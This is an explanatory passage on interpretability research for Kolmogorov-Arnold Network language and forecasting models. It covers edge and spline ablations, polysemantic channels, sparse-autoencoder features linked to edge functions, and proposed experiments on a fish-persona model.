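In a follow-up, *Temporal Functional Circuits*, Mysore (2026) argues that plotting splines doesn't by itself explain forecasts. The method traces each edge back to the time steps that influence it, then deletes edges to see how the forecast changes. It can also remove only the spline and keep the SiLU. On weather data, removing the splines had at most 41% of the effect of deleting the whole edges, which means much of what those edges contributed didn't depend on their learned shapes.

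These tests also support choosing edges by span for some purposes. Deleting the edges with the largest spans did 20 times more damage than deleting those ranked highest by a data-based measure. Large curves can therefore matter a lot to the forecast even if they are unrepresentative of the rest.

### What does channel 217 represent?

Even a complete set of curves doesn't explain what their horizontal axes represent. If the curve from channel 217 to channel 84 stays flat and then rises, it shows that high values of channel 217 increase channel 84, and roughly where the increase begins. But channel 217 is one of 384 numbers that earlier layers produce, and it may be polysemantic. Channel 84 is no easier to interpret, and it also receives input from the other 383 channels through their own curves.

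The São Paulo group didn't test what any edge means. Their pruning shows that some edges affect the average loss, but not which words or topics depend on them. The researchers say claims about circuits (groups of edges that together perform a task) would need separate interventions. Alves lists two such projects as future work: finding which tokens activate particular edges and which edges make the model talk like a fish.

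Adler, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) tried a more direct approach in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*. They trained a transformer with KAN layers on simple children's stories, then interpreted features from a sparse autoencoder instead of raw channels. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a model's internal numbers as a larger set of features, with only a few active at a time. They traced features related to sentiment back to particular edge functions, which are polynomials in this model, and changed the model's output by editing those functions.

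An edit that changes sentiment is much better evidence about an edge's role than the shape of its curve. But it doesn't show that the edge affects only sentiment, because the same edit might also change grammar or the plot of a story. Checking this requires measuring unrelated outputs before and after the edit.

ACS-USP's *KAN-LM Study* (2026) provides the trained models and code, so others can try similar experiments on the fish. For example, they could collect the tokens that push channel 217 past the point where its curve rises, then replace the curve with its average height and see which replies change. If the collected tokens were mostly about food and only replies about food changed, they would have good reason to connect that edge with food.
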